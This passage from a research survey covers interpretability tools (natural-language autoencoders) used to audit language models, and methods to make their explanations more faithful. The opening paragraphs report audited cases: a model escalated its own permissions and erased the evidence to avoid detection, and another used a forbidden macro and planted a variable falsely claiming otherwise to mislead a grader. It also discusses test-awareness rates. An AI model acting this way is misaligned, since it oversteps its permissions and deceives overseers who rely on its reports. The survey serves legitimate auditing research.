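Anthropic has used NLAs to audit several models since Opus 4.6. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers found cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model seemed to reason about a grader that the prompt never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing also describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA's explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

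Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another case from Mythos Preview, in which the task was to write a script without macros. The model used a macro anyway and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader.

In both Mythos cases, the transcript shows what the model did, but not the motive that the explanations add. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, mostly use interpretability tools for such questions about motive. They also note that most of the examples in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 come with caveats about how far to trust them.

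The most recent card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, applies these readings more systematically. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect an internal state to something the model chose to do. For awareness of being tested, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

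cheema objects that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The CHIVE results make the objection stronger. A score of 6 is a causal claim, since it means that awareness of a test shaped a choice, and the explanations in those experiments almost never stated such links. Mythos 5.2 and its tools may be different, but the 43% needs a check that doesn't depend on the same readings.

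One check would be to remove the signs of a test from those prompts and count how often the model's choice changes. This is harder than renaming a parameter, as the rewritten chemistry question showed. Karvonen and colleagues give unspoken awareness of being tested as an example of a case with no clean counterfactual.

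## Training changes meant to make explanations more faithful

Standard NLA training rewards explanations that allow the activation to be reconstructed, whether or not they are true. Researchers have therefore tried changing the reward, giving the verbalizer more input, retraining the target model and narrowing the bottleneck. Each change addresses a different problem, and several make another problem worse.

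### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished their usual 500 training iterations and trained them for 50 more with an added reward for truth. For each activation, Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations of it and the eight candidate explanations. It gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. At full strength, the reward was

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

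so the judge could add or subtract at most 0.0213. That was enough to account for about half of the variation in reward, presumably because eight explanations of the same activation reconstruct it about equally well.

Claims that the judge could check against the text became substantially more accurate. The one clear drawback was that the NLA named planted concepts less often.

The timing of the penalty mattered, because penalising false claims throughout training had made the explanations vaguer. One test text announced an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The explanation from the NLA penalised throughout training described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is harder to get wrong but less informative. With the 50-iteration version, Opus's vagueness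 rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

Opus 4.8 also graded the final accuracy, so the verbalizer may partly have learned to write claims that Opus accepts. Opus is also instructed to ignore claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state, so the reward doesn't directly depend on claims about plans or beliefs. These claims might even become more misleading, because readers will trust them more when the claims around them are right.

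A proposal on LessWrong uses a text search instead of a judge to reward the share of names, numbers and quotations in an explanation that also occur in the source text. On an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, 800 steps with this reward raised the share from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The experiment also suggests that the verbalizer corrected some details instead of just dropping them because reconstruction relies on them. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation lowered FVE by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.07 for rewriting its topics and style, even though about 90% of the original details were false.

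A text search takes little compute and isn't biased toward one judge's preferences. But it checks only whether a name occurs, so "Bob lent Alice a book" would score perfectly against a text in which Alice lent the book to Bob. The verbalizer could also raise the share of its names found in the text by copying only the few it can identify with high confidence.

### Giving the verbalizer more to read

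Rewarding true explanations can't recover information from layers or tokens the verbalizer isn't given. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained an NLA that reads 28 layers (8 to 35) at one token. It was better than the ordinary NLA at revealing secret words and planted concepts that are easier to read from early layers, and it did about as well or better on the other tests.

They then added one more input, a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier tokens. A small attention layer learns the weights during training. This helped the NLA identify when old prose was written, but made little difference elsewhere.

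In both versions the reconstructor still predicts only layer 24, because predicting more layers brought no clear benefit. The verbalizer may therefore get no reward for mentioning something useful it reads at layer 12, and Bazzani and Mossing acknowledge that it may leave such information out. Reading earlier tokens also increases the need for a text-only baseline.

To cover long transcripts with less computation, they trained another NLA on activations averaged over windows of up to 256 tokens. Averaging suits information that persists across a passage. Signs that Qwen had made up a result became easier to find as the window grew, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Secret words became harder to find as the window grew, because explanations mentioned them mainly at the start of the reply. Training on averages made it easier to find secret words and planted concepts with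 wide windows.

The NLA that combined three changes (several layers, the average of earlier tokens and the short truth phase) beat the ordinary NLA on most tests. The exceptions were the hint test and identifying a blogger's age group.

### Stopping training earlier

Bazzani and Mossing also followed 12 training runs, three for each of four recipes. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations, but after that the scores diverged:

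- **Kept rising for most of training:** naming secret words and planted concepts.
- **Stayed flat:** judging the influence of a hint and identifying a blogger's age group. The activations may contain little about age, since even Opus 4.8 has much more trouble inferring age from the text than native language or historical period.
- **Fell:** the two abilities already mentioned, naming methods for maths problems and dating old prose.

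No single stopping point in training suits every audit. An auditor looking for a secret should probably use a late version of the NLA, while one interested in unwritten reasoning may do better with an early one. Stopping early takes no extra work, but anyone who picks a version by its test score needs fresh examples to measure how good it is.

### Scoring a range of activations instead of one

None of these changes alters how reconstruction is scored. The score does not improve when an explanation adds true information that leaves the mean of the possible activations unchanged, such as "horizontal" in the example with four directions.

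Flow-NLA, the alternative from Lek and colleagues, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and asks it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation survives. An explanation earns more if it makes the noise easier to remove.

Suppose the true activation points east, at (1, 0). After correction for the factor a, the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate. Lek and colleagues draw this case in a diagram. The numbers below, for an ideal reconstructor, follow from Bayes' rule.

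| Explanation | East | North | West | South | Best estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 44% | 2% | 3% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |

The noisy copy makes west unlikely but can't separate east from north. The word "horizontal" rules out north, and the error almost disappears.

The full reward combines the errors at many noise levels:

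R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. When λ is very low, the copy is almost pure noise, so the task is again to predict the activation from the text alone. When λ is very high, the copy reveals the activation and the text hardly matters. About 96% of the variance used to rank competing explanations came from λ values between −4 and 4. With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" scores about one bit more than an uninformative explanation because it rules out half of the options.

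Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with NLAs they trained in the usual way. A judge model answered questions about the source text from the explanation alone and predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Training | Questions about the text | Predicting the response | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
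| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points and the number of writing defects by more than a third, while the explanations stayed about as useful. The explanations predicted the response less well on Qwen and Apertus, but those drops could be due to chance, since that test has only 248 conversations.

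Even so, 61% to 73% of the claims lacked support. The share of unsupported claims grew after the warm start with the usual training, but with Flow-NLA it stayed near its starting level or fell below it. So Flow-NLA mainly keeps training from making explanations worse, and does much less to correct problems learned during the warm start.

It also isn't clear why this reward should reduce false claims. The theory explains why the objective starts to reward some true information. But Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it also rewards a false name that helps to remove the noise, and they caution against attributing the whole difference to the new objective. Flow-NLA may simply move the verbalizer less far from its warm start. The similar gains in usefulness are evidence against this, though questions about topic or language don't require many specific claims. Comparing the two methods at the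 same KL divergence from the warm start, and on equally specific claims, would help to separate these explanations.

### Training the target model

No reward can make a verbalizer report facts that the activation doesn't hold in readable form. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes two fixes that Dingeto tried without success before settling on a third.

One attempt rewarded the verbalizer for grounded clauses. The reward went up, but the share of grounded claims barely changed, from 4.2% before training to 4.6% after one version of the training and 4.2% after another. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. If it puts three details into one clause, altering that clause does more damage, even though no single detail matters more than before. Even a higher share of grounded claims might not have made the explanations more faithful, because claims written in a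 private code would also count as grounded.

The other attempt trained a toy target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This deleted facts that probes could previously read from the activations. The text matched the activations better because they no longer contained the information it left out.

The method that worked, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable. Small linear classifiers, called heads, read the activation at one layer during training and predict those facts. Their error joins the model's ordinary loss:

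total loss = (error in predicting the next token) + w × (error of the heads)

The number w sets how much the heads influence training. The second term changes the target model as well as the heads, so the model learns to store the facts where a linear classifier can detect them. The correct answers come from the text, not from a reconstruction. Dingeto then tests the result with new probes and a new NLA, because the heads could have adapted to the model.

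In the toy stories, new probes read the chosen facts perfectly, and the model's ordinary loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The name, place and object appear in the story before the activation. In one run, 733 of 1,200 claims about them were false with ordinary training, and none were false with RECAP. But the verbalizer still made up later events, which the activation couldn't contain. With RECAP, 706 of 800 claims about these events were false, compared with 698 without it.

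Dingeto next continued training Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens, with heads that had to detect which of 64 common words occurred in the last 64 tokens. The probe scores in the table are the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the verbalizer's stated words that are true | 0–6% | 44–46% |
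| Share of the words present that the verbalizer mentions | 7% | 29% |
| Probe ranks the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The repair therefore carried over almost completely to the probe but only partly to the verbalizer, which still got more than half of the words it named wrong. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for true words and a richer input didn't close the gap between the verbalizer and the probe. The result in the last row is the most useful because it means an auditor can check the verbalizer's claims against a probe. The reconstruction score can't replace this check, since false wording can score almost as well.

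RECAP increases the model's loss more when the list of chosen words is longer. The extra loss was 0.010 nats with 64 words, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.14 to 0.20 nats with 512 words. For words outside the list, the probe did no better than in the ordinary model. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the heads, but using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it.

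RECAP also requires someone to choose the facts in advance, which limits its value for finding problems nobody has thought of. And a fact can be readable from an activation without the model using it. Dingeto reports that changing the activation barely affected the model's behaviour.

### Making the text rule out rivals

Denamganaï proposes changing the NLA's objective so that a true description has to beat false ones about the same activation. A standard loss of this kind is

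loss = max(0, m − score of the true description + score of the best rival)

It reaches zero once the true description beats every rival by a margin m.

In Denamganaï's measurements, changing one claim adds 0.06 degrees of error, which lowers the cosine by only 0.0004, so the usual reward barely changes. With a margin of, say, 0.05, the new loss would be 0.0496, nearly as high as if the two descriptions had scored the same, so training would push strongly to separate their scores.

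Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but one related result is mildly encouraging. A small probe on the reconstructor's output separated original explanations from superficially altered ones with a score of 0.903, while the usual cosine scored 0.533. The output may therefore contain information that the cosine discards. But superficial alterations don't necessarily make a claim false, so the probe may be detecting edits rather than falsehoods.

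It is also unclear where the true descriptions would come from. Using the NLA's own explanations, as Denamganaï's experiments did, would often reward one false claim over another. Researchers could use only claims that the source text supports, but the training would then cover only claims about the input. For claims about the model's internal state, Denamganaï suggests causing the state, for instance by steering the model while leaving the transcript unchanged. Researchers would then know which description was right, if they had confirmed that the steering worked.

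### Narrowing the channel

CBM researchers can reduce leakage by letting less information through the bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues compared their penalty on extra information with two designs that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor. The autoregressive CBM predicts each concept partly from the previous ones, and the stochastic CBM models how the concepts vary together. The table shows label accuracy.

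| Model | Shapes | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Autoregressive, yes-or-no concepts | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Stochastic, yes-or-no concepts | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Weak penalty | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Strong penalty | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

How much performance drops depends mostly on how much the concept list leaves out. The drop is severe for the shapes, where the concepts provide little information about the label, and small for the animals.

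On the shapes, the weak penalty cut the measured extra information about wall and floor colours from 18.1% to 2.5% with no loss of accuracy. But the model still gets every shape right, while the listed concepts seem to support an accuracy of only about 30%, so it must still be passing on information they don't contain. The representation may encode the shape directly, which a measurement of colours would miss. Accuracy well above what the true concepts allow is therefore a sign of leakage, even when a direct measurement finds little.

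A model can also pass along only a few concepts for each prediction. A short list leaves less room for extra information, and a person can read all of it. However, it also covers less, as Predictive Concept Decoders showed on trick prompts.

For free text, the closest equivalent is a limit on length. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B that lose 0.002 of their reward per token. Their explanations were about 40% shorter, with a fairly small loss in performance. Shorter text has less room for filler, but it can be just as false. Pressure to be brief could also favour dense, odd wording, so these NLAs in particular should go through the paraphrase test.

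### Matching each repair to a test

A repaired explainer will tend to score better with the judge or reconstructor used to train it. Lek and colleagues avoided part of this problem because they graded explanations with a judge that played no role in the reward. For each repair, the table lists a suggested check that is also independent of the reward.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Test that should confirm it |
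|---|---|---|
| Reward for true claims | False claims about the input | A judge from another model family checks claims of equal specificity against the text |
| More layers and earlier tokens | Information outside the activation that the NLA reads | A new judge looks for planted concepts and secret words, with a text-only baseline |
| Stopping earlier | Loss of useful information late in training | A new judge runs the audit tasks on examples that played no part in choosing the stopping point |
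| Flow-NLA | No credit for true information that leaves the mean unchanged | A new judge answers questions that separate closely related texts, and a separately trained denoiser scores the explanations |
| RECAP | Facts that the activation doesn't hold in readable form, and private codes | New probes read the chosen facts, and an independent reconstructor tests the claims about them |
| Loss over true and rival descriptions | Single false claims that hardly affect the score | An independent reconstructor ranks new pairs whose truth a separate judge has checked |
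| Yes-or-no concepts and penalties on extra information | Leakage through concept scores | A label predictor trained separately on the true concepts shows how much accuracy they support |
| Short concept lists | Too many scores for a reader to check, with room for leakage | A control with random words in place of the concepts, using a newly trained label predictor |
| Length penalty | Padding and repetition | An independent reconstructor scores paraphrases of the shortened text, and a new judge checks its claims |
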